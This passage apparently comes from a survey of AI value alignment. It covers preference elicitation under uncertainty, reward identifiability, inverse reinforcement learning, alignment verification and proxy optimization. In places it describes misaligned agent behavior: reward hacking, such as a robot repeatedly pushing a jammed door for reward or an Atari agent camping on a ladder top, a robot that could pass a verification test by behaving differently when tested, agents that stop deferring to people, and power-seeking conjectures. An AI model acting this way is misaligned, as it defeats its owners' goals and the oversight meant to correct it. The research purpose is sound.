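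He also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents that are uncertain of their objectives will try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He does not prove either conjecture.

### What forced choices hide

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that the person usually has to pick one and can't reply that the two are incomparable. Eckersley objects that even systems that accept such a reply treat it as meaning that the person doesn't know or finds the options about equally good, when she may be torn between aims she can't trade off.

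Benavoli and his coauthors model a person as having two value functions. When she must choose between options she finds incomparable, she combines the two with a weight that varies from one choice to the next. Suppose the client considers only commute and rent, and her weight on commute averages 0.5 but typically varies by 0.1. N then beats P by 0.05 on average, yet she would pick P about 24 percent of the time. If N instead beat P by 0.05 on both attributes, she would pick N every time.

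An AI that sees only her choices may mistake this inconsistency for error. In the model, a robot can act at once, defer to the person or do nothing. If it is certain what she wants and thinks she makes mistakes, it never gains by deferring to her. A perfectly rational person can therefore lose her supervision of the robot just because of how her preferences were collected. If she can answer "incomparable" and is rational, deferring to her is never a dominated choice. However, the robot then has to learn several value functions instead of one, so it is likely to be less certain and to defer more often.

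Benavoli and colleagues overstate their result when they call current alignment training "flawed from the start." The robot stops deferring only if it is certain about what the person wants, and one that keeps track of its uncertainty may still defer to her. The assistant can also learn her average weights from forced choices, which is enough to predict that she will usually choose N. But it can't learn from them that she could reasonably have gone either way, so it can't tell when to leave the decision to her.

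### Can undecided preferences lead to a loss?

Suppose the client has reserved P, and the letting agency offers to exchange it for N. It then offers to exchange N for flat K, which is in the same building as P but scores 0.05 lower on every attribute. Her order doesn't decide between P and N, or between N and K. If the assistant treats any undecided exchange as acceptable, it may agree to both and leave her with K, which is worse than P by 0.05 whatever her weights are.

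This is a version of an old objection to incomplete preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes the general form. One argues that rationality requires something by showing that an otherwise rational agent who violates the requirement would, in some situation, pay for what it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. Some writers on AI conclude that capable agents must have complete preferences and maximize expected utility.

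The forum post *there are no coherence theorems* denies that any theorem supports this conclusion. It reviews the theorems usually cited and finds that none states that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk pursuing dominated strategies. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, includes completeness among the conditions that an expected utility maximizer satisfies, but it doesn't show that an agent without complete preferences will lose anything.

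The assistant can avoid the loss by remembering the options it has given up or turned down and refusing any option worse than one of them. It may exchange P for N, but it then refuses K. If it knows about both offers in advance, it can also compare whole plans and see that keeping P dominates the plan that ends with K. Centroid weights prevent the loss too, because the assistant then accepts an exchange only if it raises the total, and N's total is lower than P's.

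Critics reply that an agent with such a memory gradually acquires complete preferences. Once the assistant has exchanged P for N and refused K, it behaves just like an agent that valued N at least as much as P all along. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* finds completeness quite reasonable and asks for a concrete example of a highly capable and useful system without it.

When an assistant acts for someone else, though, it matters where an apparent preference came from. The assistant's record shows that it chose N when the client's order didn't determine the choice, perhaps only because the agency offered N first. If the assistant later treats that choice as evidence that the client prefers N, it will attribute to her a preference she never expressed.

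## Which questions about values are worth asking

Flat P minimizes the maximum regret, but the client could still lose up to 0.133 by taking it instead of N. If the assistant can reach her in time, it can reduce that figure by asking about her values, which decision analysts call elicitation. N is better if 0.4w₂ + 0.3w₃ exceeds 0.3w₁, where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are her weights on commute, rent and space. Otherwise P is at least as good. N is 15 minutes further from work than P but costs 200 pounds a month less and has more space, so the assistant only has to find out whether the savings and the space are worth the extra travel to her, not her exact weights.

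### A loop of questions

Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2001), in *UCP-Networks*, describe a procedure for choosing such questions by computer. It starts from C, the set of feasible weights, and repeats these steps:

1. Find the option with the lowest worst-case regret over C. That regret is MMR(C).
2. Stop if MMR(C) is below a chosen threshold.
3. Score each possible question by the reduction in regret that it guarantees, which is the reduction after its least helpful answer.
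4. Stop if no question's score exceeds its cost. Otherwise ask the one with the highest score, add the answer to C as a new constraint and start again.

For a question q with possible answers r, the score is

MI(q) = min over r of [MMR(C) − MMR(C with r added)]

The table applies this to P and N, assuming every minute and every pound counts equally. The middle columns show the flat the assistant would choose after each answer and the most the client could then lose.

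| Question for the client | If yes | If no | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you travel 15 minutes longer to save 200 pounds a month and have N's extra space? | N, 0 | P, 0 | 0.133 |
| Would you travel 10 minutes longer to save 200 pounds a month? | N, 0.067 | P, 0.025 | 0.067 |
| Would you travel 15 minutes longer to save 200 pounds a month? | N, 0 | P, 0.090 | 0.043 |
| Does space count at least half as much as rent? | P, 0.133 | P, 0.100 | 0 |

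The first question scores highest, but it only asks the client to choose between P and N. When she can easily compare two flats, the procedure is no better than letting her pick. It becomes useful when the list is too long for her to go through or the options differ in too many ways to weigh at once. The second question leaves out space, so it is easier to answer and still halves the possible loss.

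If she answers no to the second question, P can be worse than N by at most 0.025, so no further question can improve the choice by more than that. If answering another would take more time and trouble than that improvement is worth to her, the assistant should sign for P, even though N might still be slightly better.

Going by the worst case can also make the assistant ask too many questions. If all the feasible weights are equally likely, P's expected regret before any questions is only 0.02, so even a perfect answer is worth only 0.02 on average. If a question costs 0.05, an assistant that goes by the worst case will ask it, while one that goes by the average won't. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman accept that comparing a worst-case improvement with a cost is debatable. Averages are the better guide if the assistant has some evidence about what people like this client want.

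The procedure is also greedy, meaning it evaluates questions one at a time, so it can miss two questions that help only in combination. Planning several questions ahead would fix this, but the computation quickly becomes too large.

### Why the best specification can be incomplete

Salo and Hämäläinen use a small model to show how the cost of questions affects the precision worth aiming for. It has two attributes, and the options lie along a quarter circle, as in McClelland's example. The true ratio of the first weight to the second is r, which is at least 1. The person gives an upper bound of rε on this ratio, where ε is at least 1 and measures her imprecision. The analyst then picks the option that would be best if her bound were the true ratio, and she loses

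L(r, ε) = [√(1 + r²) − (1 + r²ε)/√(1 + r²ε²)] / (1 + r)

If the true ratio is 2, a bound of 2.2 loses less than 0.1 percent of the best total, a bound of 3 loses 1 percent, and a bound of 4 loses 2.4 percent. With no bound, the analyst picks the option that is best on the first attribute alone and loses 10.6 percent, so a rough answer avoids most of the loss.

Let σ stand for the typical size of her error and C(σ) for the cost of getting it that low. The analyst's problem is to minimize

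expected loss(σ) + C(σ)

Salo and Hämäläinen conclude that if high precision takes enough effort, the total of effort and expected loss is lowest at some σ above zero, so it is better to leave the specification incomplete. The effort doesn't have to be very great, because when ε is close to 1, the loss grows with the square of the error and a small error adds almost no loss. For example, if the expected loss is kσ² and the effort is c/σ, the total is lowest when σ is the cube root of c/(2k), which is zero only if questions take no effort.

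The model is only a way of thinking about the problem, but it supports the rule that another question is worth asking only if it should improve the decision enough to justify the effort. When there are many options, Salo and Hämäläinen also suggest starting with wide ranges that almost certainly contain the true weights. These can rule out many dominated options with little effort, and the analyst can then ask for narrower ranges to compare the rest. Wide ranges are unlikely to rule out any options when only a few similar ones remain.

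### How many questions it takes

In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (2006), Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues tested regret-based elicitation on much larger choices. In one, a simulated customer rents a car described by 26 attributes, with about 62 billion possible combinations. At the start, the best recommendation could fall short of the best car's value by about 18 percent. This gap fell below 2 percent after 80 questions and almost to zero after 160. In a house-buying problem with 48 million combinations, the gap fell from 40 percent to under 5 percent in about 120 questions.

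Each question asked whether one number in the customer's value function was above or below the middle of its possible range. The simplest strategy is to always ask about the number with the widest range. This guarantees steady progress, but it did poorly because it wasted questions on cars that nobody could rent. A much better strategy is to ask about the least certain number that affects either the current recommendation or the alternative that could beat it by the most. In small tests, this reduced regret almost as fast as trying out every possible question in advance.

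Some questions are easier to answer than others. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, cite research suggesting that people can meaningfully compare options on at most five or six attributes. They therefore relied mainly on questions about a few attributes at a time. In a car-rental problem, such questions cut the worst-case regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 steps. Only strategies that also asked about complete cars brought the regret to zero. Plain comparisons, which are easier than questions involving numbers, worked very well for about the first ten steps.

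An agent often has a good option well before it can prove the option is good. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applied the same approach to small planning problems with 50 unknown rewards. On average, the method needed fewer than 50 yes-or-no questions to find a near-optimal policy and up to 100 to prove a policy optimal. Many of the later questions therefore improved the guarantee more than the choice of policy. After the proof, the unknown rewards' ranges still had 68 percent of their original total width, because the method had asked nothing about most of the rewards.

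### Questions for one choice or for many

Questions the agent skipped can matter when new options appear. Suppose the client says she prefers P to N, which reduces P's regret to zero. Then flat G comes onto the market, with scores of 0.8 on commute, 0.5 on rent and 0.9 on space. P could now be worse than G by up to 0.085, because the agent learned little from her answer about how much space matters to her compared with commute.

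If the agent will face many such choices, it may be better to learn all the weights at once. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues did this for the policy that allocates donor hearts in the United States, in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026). They asked people to compare overall results, such as survival after transplants and deaths on the waiting list. The results didn't have to be currently achievable, because what is achievable changes with the patients, the supply of donors and medical practice.

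Participants answered about 40 questions on average. The researchers combined their answers into one value function and used it to design a policy, which achieved 95 percent of the value possible with perfect hindsight, compared with 66 percent for the current policy. Zilberstein and colleagues also prove that the number of questions needed to learn d weights to within error ε grows at least as fast as d log(1/ε). This bound depends on the number of attributes and the precision, but not on the number of options. Forty questions are worth asking for a policy that will decide many transplants, but would be too many for renting one flat.

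### Looking more closely at the options

Sometimes a question about an option is worth more than one about weights. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, study people who are uncertain about their own values and can pause to think before acting. They model this thinking as refinement, in which someone splits an option into more specific versions and values each one. In their example, an arborist and a baker fight over a rare orange until they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

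Their main theorem has two conditions. The first is that the person expects refinement neither to raise nor to lower an option's value on average. If option A splits into versions worth u₁ and u₂, with probabilities q and 1 − q, then its current value must be

U(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]

The second is that she thinks the two versions might differ in value. Refining her best option then has a positive expected gain, because she can choose the better version instead of accepting the average. Suppose N is worth 0.69 to the client, and she expects one of two possible leases to make it worth 0.74 and the other 0.64, but doesn't yet know which. If both are equally likely, reading them and choosing the better one gains her 0.05.

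The first condition rules out a person who already expects a closer look to lower her valuation. If she thought it would probably lower N's value to 0.60, then 0.69 was too high to begin with, and comparing it with her later valuation would make refinement look harmful. The condition is reasonable for careful people but not for those who habitually overrate what they haven't examined. London and Mohseni show that if each refinement subtracts a fixed amount of value and the expected gains keep shrinking toward zero, she should stop once the next expected gain is smaller than that amount.

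Refinement can also make weights unnecessary. If N is 30 minutes from work by bus but 15 by bicycle, and the client is happy to cycle, N ties with P on commute and beats it on rent and space. The assistant can then choose N without knowing more about her weights. The theorem for such cases shows only that this has some chance of happening, if the person's beliefs allow for it, so the assistant can't use it to decide how often to look for such cases.

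### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

People who teach a robot by demonstration tend to focus on some aspects of a task and neglect others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this to choose questions. The robot first works out which features the demonstrations covered well, which they neglected and which don't matter. It keeps what it learned about the well-covered features, discards its estimates for the neglected ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which is better, choosing the pairs from which it should learn most about the weights.

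The tests used two simulated settings. In Stove, a robot arm carries a sharp utensil near a stove, a person and an overhead rack. In Coffee, it carries a cup near a laptop and a person. Each setting had four relevant features and four distractions, and the simulated teacher neglected one or two of the relevant ones. The main baseline used the same kind of questions but started from everything the demonstrations seemed to show, including their errors. Across 20 combinations of neglected features, the new method earned 13 percent more reward than this baseline after 5 questions and 11 percent more after 10. The largest advantage was 31 percent after 4 questions, when the teacher in Stove had neglected both the distance to the person and where the utensil pointed.

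The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about. In a study with 12 people, this explanation and the corrected starting point each improved what the robot learned in 10 questions, and they worked best together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features in this study, while in the simulations it had to work out the list itself. When it wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started worse.

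Explanations can also make people focus too narrowly. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. Answers about that feature alone didn't show the robot how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the feature over the others.

### Why the answers can mislead

Regret calculations normally treat every answer as true. Suppose the client's real weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. She would then slightly prefer to travel 10 minutes longer to save 200 pounds, but when asked, she says no by mistake. The assistant calculates that P loses at most 0.025, when it actually loses 0.03. The questions that Boutilier and colleagues used can't reveal such a mistake, because both possible answers to each question are always consistent with the earlier answers.

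Zilberstein and colleagues allow for a margin of error instead. If the margin is 0.02 and the client says she prefers P to N, the assistant concludes only that N is at most 0.02 better than P. This gives a weaker but more realistic guarantee. People are most likely to answer wrongly when two options are nearly tied, so a single mistake usually does little harm in a direct choice between them. It can do more harm later if the assistant uses the answer to rule out weights for other decisions.

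A harder problem is that a question can create the preference it asks about. A client who has never compared travel time with rent may make up an answer on the spot, and a different wording or order might have produced another. Boutilier and colleagues set this problem aside, and Braziunas and Boutilier left the effects of wording and order to future experiments with people. The calculated regret falls with each answer, even if she made it up, so it can be low when she has no settled weights. The assistant could ask about the same tradeoff again in different words and treat the weights as still open if her answer changes.

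Some options are too complicated for a person to judge. Comparing two complete policies for a robot or a hospital means imagining how each would work out in thousands of situations. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* suggests showing people summaries, such as how often each important event would occur. Zilberstein and colleagues similarly ask about the results of a transplant policy instead of its rules. People can answer such questions, but their answers lead to a good choice only if the agent predicts the results correctly and the summary includes everything they care about.

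None of these methods reliably finds an attribute missing from the agent's list. If dryness isn't on the list, the damp flat M has a calculated regret of zero, so the loop stops before the agent asks anything. The robot in Merker and colleagues' experiments can notice that a teacher neglected a feature, but only if that feature is already on its list. London and Mohseni can use a single "catch-all" option to represent the options nobody has thought of, but the person still has to guess what it is worth.

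Before signing, the assistant could ask the client whether there is anything else she would want to know about M. That question might save her from a damp flat, but the loop would never select it, because it can't calculate the regret from an attribute it doesn't include.

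## Tasks with many steps: how much of the reward function matters

Choosing a flat takes one decision, but a robot that looks after a house makes thousands, and each one affects what it can do next. AI researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in one of several states and picks an action. The action and chance together determine the next state, according to rules called the dynamics. The reward function can assign numbers to states and to moves between them. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and its value is the total reward the agent can expect from following it, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward by 10 percent.

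### Policies as options

Suppose a household robot starts in the hall and can move to the kitchen but not the study, which is locked. The robot receives a room's reward for every step it begins there. The table shows the discounted number of steps three policies spend in each room, using a discount factor of 0.9.

| Policy | Hall | Kitchen | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the hall | 10 | 0 | 0 |
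| Go back and forth | 5.3 | 4.7 | 0 |
| Go to the kitchen and stay | 1 | 9 | 0 |

If f is a policy's count for a room and r is the room's reward, the policy's value is

V = r(hall)·f(hall) + r(kitchen)·f(kitchen) + r(study)·f(study)

This is a weighted sum, with the counts as scores and the rewards as weights. If the reward is itself a weighted sum of features, such as noise and cleanliness, each score is the discounted total of one feature. Rewards can be negative and don't have to sum to 1, but the corner test still works if linear statements confine them to a bounded set. If the owner says only that the robot is more useful in the kitchen than in the hall, the best policy is to go to the kitchen and stay there. It beats waiting by 9 times the difference between the two rewards, and beats going back and forth by 4.3 times that difference.

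The sum assumes that a step in the kitchen is worth the same whatever the robot did earlier. If cleaning a clean kitchen is worth less, the state has to record whether the kitchen is already clean.

An agent can often ignore most of the reward function. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* includes a test in which an agent divides computing resources between two servers as demand changes. The task has 900 combinations of state and action, but about 200 questions about the rewards for only 12 percent of them reduced the possible regret almost to zero.

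### Policies that are best for some reward

Even small tasks have a huge number of policies. With 64 states and two actions in each, there are about 18 quintillion ways to assign one action to every state, but most of these policies are not the best one for any reward function the person might have.

Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one feasible reward function. This is the same condition that made a flat potentially optimal. Flat S failed it despite being undominated, because a mixture of other flats always beat S, though no single flat did. Nobody can rent a mixture of flats, but a robot can choose at random between several policies before it starts, and the value of doing so is the average of their values. For policies, being undominated and being potentially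 optimal are therefore equivalent, apart from ties.

Regan and Boutilier's algorithm starts with one nondominated policy and tries changing its action in a single state. If the changed policy beats every policy found so far under some feasible reward, the algorithm adds the best policy for that reward to its list. It stops when no single-state change to any policy on the list leads to a new addition. Regan and Boutilier ran it on random tasks with 64 states described by yes-or-no attributes, with an unknown reward for each answer.

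| Attributes in the reward | Average number of nondominated policies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 760 |
| 4 | 6,116 |

More attributes let the reward vary in more ways from state to state, and each pattern can favor a different policy. Adding states matters much less. With two attributes, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average only from 3.5 to 11.3.

This growth is a bigger problem for the computer than for the person. Thirteen ideal yes-or-no answers can single out one of 6,116 policies, but the algorithm took 22 hours on average to list them. An agent that only needs low regret can use a shorter list. In tasks with 256 states and three attributes, 500 policies were enough to calculate the minimax regret to within 2 percent. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, also shorten the list as the person answers questions, because each answer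 can rule out policies that might have been best.

### Different rewards, same behavior

Two reward functions can look very different and still lead to the same behavior. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward function leave the best policies the same. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one. Another is potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a term to the reward for every move from s to a new state s′:

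R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the kitchen has a potential of 5 and the other rooms have 0. The robot then gets an extra 4.5 for entering the kitchen, but loses 0.5 for every step it stays and 5 when it leaves. If it stays forever, the discounted losses add up to 4.5. If it leaves right after entering, the discounted loss cancels the gain from entering. In general, all the potentials cancel except that of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

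Scaling and potential shaping are harmless under any dynamics, but shaping depends on the discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that data that can't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions aren't enough to guarantee good behavior under a different discount factor. If the robot above uses a discount factor of 0.99, the losses from staying in the kitchen add up to 49.5 instead of 4.5. If each step in the kitchen is really worth 1, the shaped reward lowers the value of going there from 99 to 54.

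Other changes are harmless only while the dynamics stay the same. Suppose a robot can throw laundry at a basket and hits it half the time. Rewards of 10 for a hit and 0 for a miss average 5, the same as a reward of 5 for both, so if carrying the laundry over is worth 7, the robot should carry it under both rewards. If its aim becomes perfect, it should throw under the first reward and still carry under the second. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution. Rewards for moves the robot can never make can also change freely. In a fixed environment, any change is harmless if it keeps the same actions best in every state.

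More data doesn't always settle which of these rewards is right. If a person always picks the better of two routes, her choices show only how she ranks them. If she sometimes picks the worse one, and does so less often when the difference in reward is larger, the frequency of her mistakes also shows how large the difference is. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of this kind can reveal more about the reward than perfect ones.

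### When the locked door opens

The household robot's table has only zeros in the study column, because the robot can't reach the study under any policy. A reward of −100 for the study therefore leads to the same behavior as a reward of 100. Watching the owner move around the house doesn't reveal which is right, and neither does asking her to compare routes the robot can take.

Then someone unlocks the door. Going to the study and staying there takes 1 step in the hall and 9 in the study. If the hall is worth 0 per step, the kitchen 1 and the study x, the robot can get 9 in the kitchen or 9x in the study. It should choose the study if x is more than 1, but it has no information about x. It would likewise lack information about the value of a new flat or a patch of lava. If the study is on its map, the robot can at least notice that this information is missing by checking which rooms it can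 newly reach.

A change in the dynamics of familiar rooms is harder to handle. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a learning method can't detect S′-redistribution, its old data are consistent with any combination of expected rewards in the new environment for the actions whose results have changed. This result applies only when rewards can depend on where an action leads, because S′-redistribution is impossible if they depend only on the state and the action.

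But potential shaping then becomes risky. Suppose the robot has learned to assign the kitchen example's shaped reward of 4.5 to the action "go to the kitchen", whether or not it gets there. This works until the kitchen door jams. The robot then collects 4.5 for every push on the door, a discounted total of 45, while the owner gets nothing. If the study is open and worth 2 per step, the robot ignores it, because going there is worth only 18.

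### Learning rewards that work elsewhere

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behavior. An expert doesn't keep pushing a jammed door, so a demonstration with the door jammed would correct the robot's mistake. Earlier work proved that an expert's complete policies in two suitably different environments can identify the reward up to an added constant, which is enough to act well under any new dynamics.

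Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this guarantee can fail when the learner has a limited number of demonstrations. In their example, the expert gets a reward of 1 for each step in the second of two states. Actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment and almost none in the second, so the expert acts nearly at random in both. The opposite reward, −1 for each step in the second state, fits these demonstrations almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do matter, an agent that uses this opposite reward loses about 4.81. For scale, a reward of 1 at every step would total 10.

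The two environments differed, so they met the old condition, but the difference was too small. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour instead measure the difference as an angle between the sets of reward changes that are undetectable in each environment. Their upper bound on the loss in a new environment shrinks as the angle grows, and halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. A reward learned in a single environment has a useful guarantee only in similar environments.

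In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment in which the expert demonstrates. Their method picks the one expected to reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They tested it on small random tasks with 20 states, using ten training environments and 100 demonstrations. The table gives the largest loss across 1,000 new environments.

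| How the learner used the training environments | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the most informative each time | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Took each in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Learned a reward in one | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copied the expert's behavior in one | 0.150 | 0.200 |

When the environments differed evenly, variety mattered more than clever selection. In both sets, a reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the expert's behavior there. Only rewards learned in several environments carried over better than copied behavior, which is the advantage researchers often cite when they recommend learning rewards.

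An environment can be useful even if its task is impossible. In a second test with 100 mazes, the method often chose mazes whose goals were blocked. The expert wandered evenly around these, which showed that no ordinary square was worth more than another. The method did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100.

Villin and colleagues also prove a limit for environments outside the training set. One part of the loss shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but the other comes from parts of the reward that no training environment reveals, so further demonstrations in those environments can't reduce it. For example, if the study is locked in every training house, the robot can't learn how valuable the study is.

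### Testing a robot with a few questions

Someone deciding whether to use a robot doesn't need to know its whole reward function, only whether it will act well. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for the shortest test that can establish this. They call a robot aligned in an environment if its policy is optimal under the person's reward from every state. A looser definition allows the policy's value to fall short of the optimum by up to a small amount ε.

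Suppose the person and the robot both have rewards that are weighted sums of the same features. For each state s, the test compares a best action a with a worse action b. Let Φ(s, a) list the discounted total of each feature if the robot takes action a and then follows the person's best policy. A robot with weights w′ is aligned if

w′·(Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

for every such comparison. Together, these conditions mark out a region of weights, much like P's region in the triangle of weights for the flats. The inequality has to be strict because a robot with weights of zero is indifferent between all policies and might follow a terrible one.

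Many of the conditions are redundant. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, set on a small island, the reward is 50 for reaching the green goal, −1 for each white square and −50 for each blue square, which is water. Two questions are enough to verify any robot that maximizes a weighted sum of the three colors: whether it would rather reach the goal than cross more white squares, and whether it prefers white squares to water.

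The number of questions the test needs depends on what the robot can answer. If it can report its weights, one question is enough. If it can report only the reward of a given state, the test needs at most one question per feature. If the tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given state, no test can prove exact alignment, because a robot that acts partly at random might do something else next time.

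Brown and colleagues also built tests for a simulated car from a person's choices between pairs of drives. When a simulated person answered 100 such questions, a test using only six of them classified every robot correctly. The method's accuracy is limited by the quality of the person's answers, and in a first trial with real people's answers it was 72 percent.

Their most surprising result is that two questions can establish that a robot is aligned to within ε in every environment with the same states and reward, even if the actions, dynamics and discount factor differ. By contrast, the number of questions needed to learn the robot's reward grows with the logarithm of the number of states and with the precision required.

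However, each of the two questions requires the tester to build an artificial environment and see the robot's action in every state, which would be impossible for most real tasks. The proof also assumes that the robot is perfectly rational and pursues the same reward in the test as in use. A robot that behaves differently when tested could pass and still act badly. And because the states must stay the same, the result covers a locked study only if a locked study is already one of those states.

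### When a means gets its own reward

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* warns that people may confuse a state's reward with its long-term value. For example, a hallway may have no reward in itself, but a robot's owner might call it a good place for the robot to be because it leads to the kitchen. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much damage this confusion can do.

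Their example has three states. In the common state, the agent gets 0. If it tries to leave, it reaches the instrumental state with probability ε at each step. The instrumental state costs 1 per step and leads to the goal, which is worth a large amount M. From the goal, the agent always returns to the common state. It can also stay in the common state or the instrumental state for as long as it likes. The person wants the highest average reward per step, so the agent should always keep moving, which earns

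ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.97. The worst policy is to stay in the instrumental state forever, which gives an average of −1. Suppose the agent's reward is correct except in the instrumental state.

| Agent's reward for the instrumental state | Its average if it keeps moving | Its average if it stays there | True average of the policy it picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 0.97 | −1 | 0.97 |
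| 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 5 | −1 |

The agent switches from the best policy to the worst once the reward passes εM/(1 + ε), or 0.99. Marklund and colleagues describe the confusion as a mixture of true reward and long-term value. The instrumental state has almost as much long-term value as the goal because it leads directly to the goal, so the agent switches once long-term value makes up just over 2 percent of the mixture.

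The agent can reach the goal, which is worth 100, so rarely that every policy's true average reward lies between −1 and 0.97. An error of 2 is only 2% of the goal's value, but it is as large as that whole range. As with weights on rent, the size of an error has to be judged against the range of the available options. The harm is still limited in absolute terms, because the loss per step is no larger than the error in the reward.

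Common methods of learning from human choices can produce this confusion. They typically assume that people compare two short stretches of behavior by the rewards within them. If people also consider where each stretch leads, the method can end up treating long-term value as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single moves, the learned reward can equal the long-term value plus a constant. In their example, the agent then picks the worst policy even if M is only slightly above 1, as long as ε is small.

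They prove this only for the three-state example, but they expect the same problem wherever the real goal is hard to revisit and a low-reward step toward it is easy to repeat. One example comes from a 2018 study of agents that learned Atari games from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward function favored the top of the ladder, so the agent climbed up and stayed there.

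Potential shaping can reward progress without this effect. If the top of the ladder has a positive potential, the agent gets a reward for reaching it but no more for staying there. With discounting, it slowly loses that reward while it stays.

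## Missing attributes and wrong tradeoffs under strong optimization

In the three-state example, a single wrong reward made the agent switch from the best policy to the worst, although the loss at each step was small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a single omission from a powerful agent's values could eliminate almost everything of value. He wrote that unless the future inherits human values reliably and in detail, it "will contain almost nothing of worth."

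Yudkowsky imagines an agent that has nearly all of human value except boredom. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another agent knows which feelings people enjoy but not that those feelings should be about something real, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A third cares about everything except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them. He thinks more than one omission would be this bad, though not every one.

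The post gives examples and leaves the full defense to his other writing. In each example, an agent pursues a proxy, a value function that stands in for the true one, as far as it can. Neth calls a proxy that leaves out some attributes a subset proxy in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). Formal models of such agents show how much value can be lost when a proxy omits attributes, and what the loss depends on.

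### Proxies that leave out an attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a state of the world by its levels of L attributes, all of which the person wants more of. Each attribute i has a lowest possible level bᵢ. A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute, so once resources run out, at C(s) = 0, more of one attribute means less of another. The agent's proxy rises with J < L of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The agent moves through feasible states until the proxy reaches its maximum.

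Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four levels, and the squares of the levels can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The table follows one possible path, which starts with revenue and engagement at 3 and diversity and well-being at about 6.4.

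| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True value rises with the proxy until all four levels reach 5, which is the best feasible state. As the proxy rises by its last 1.1 points, true value falls by 4.4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true value ends lower than it started whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

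Their first theorem is that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were not, the agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would rise, so the state would not have been final. Minimizing the missing attributes may be harmless, because some attributes aren't worth the resources they use.

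By a second theorem, the loss has no limit if, for every value u, the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u form a compact set. Compact here means that the set includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The condition tends to hold when each further unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less value than the last.

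If the set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy value. The agent can reach a higher proxy value by lowering a missing attribute further and using the freed resources to raise the attributes in the proxy, so it ends up outside the set, in a state worth less than u. This holds for any u, however low, if the missing attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness is also necessary for this guarantee to hold for every subset proxy.

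### How far the missing attribute can fall

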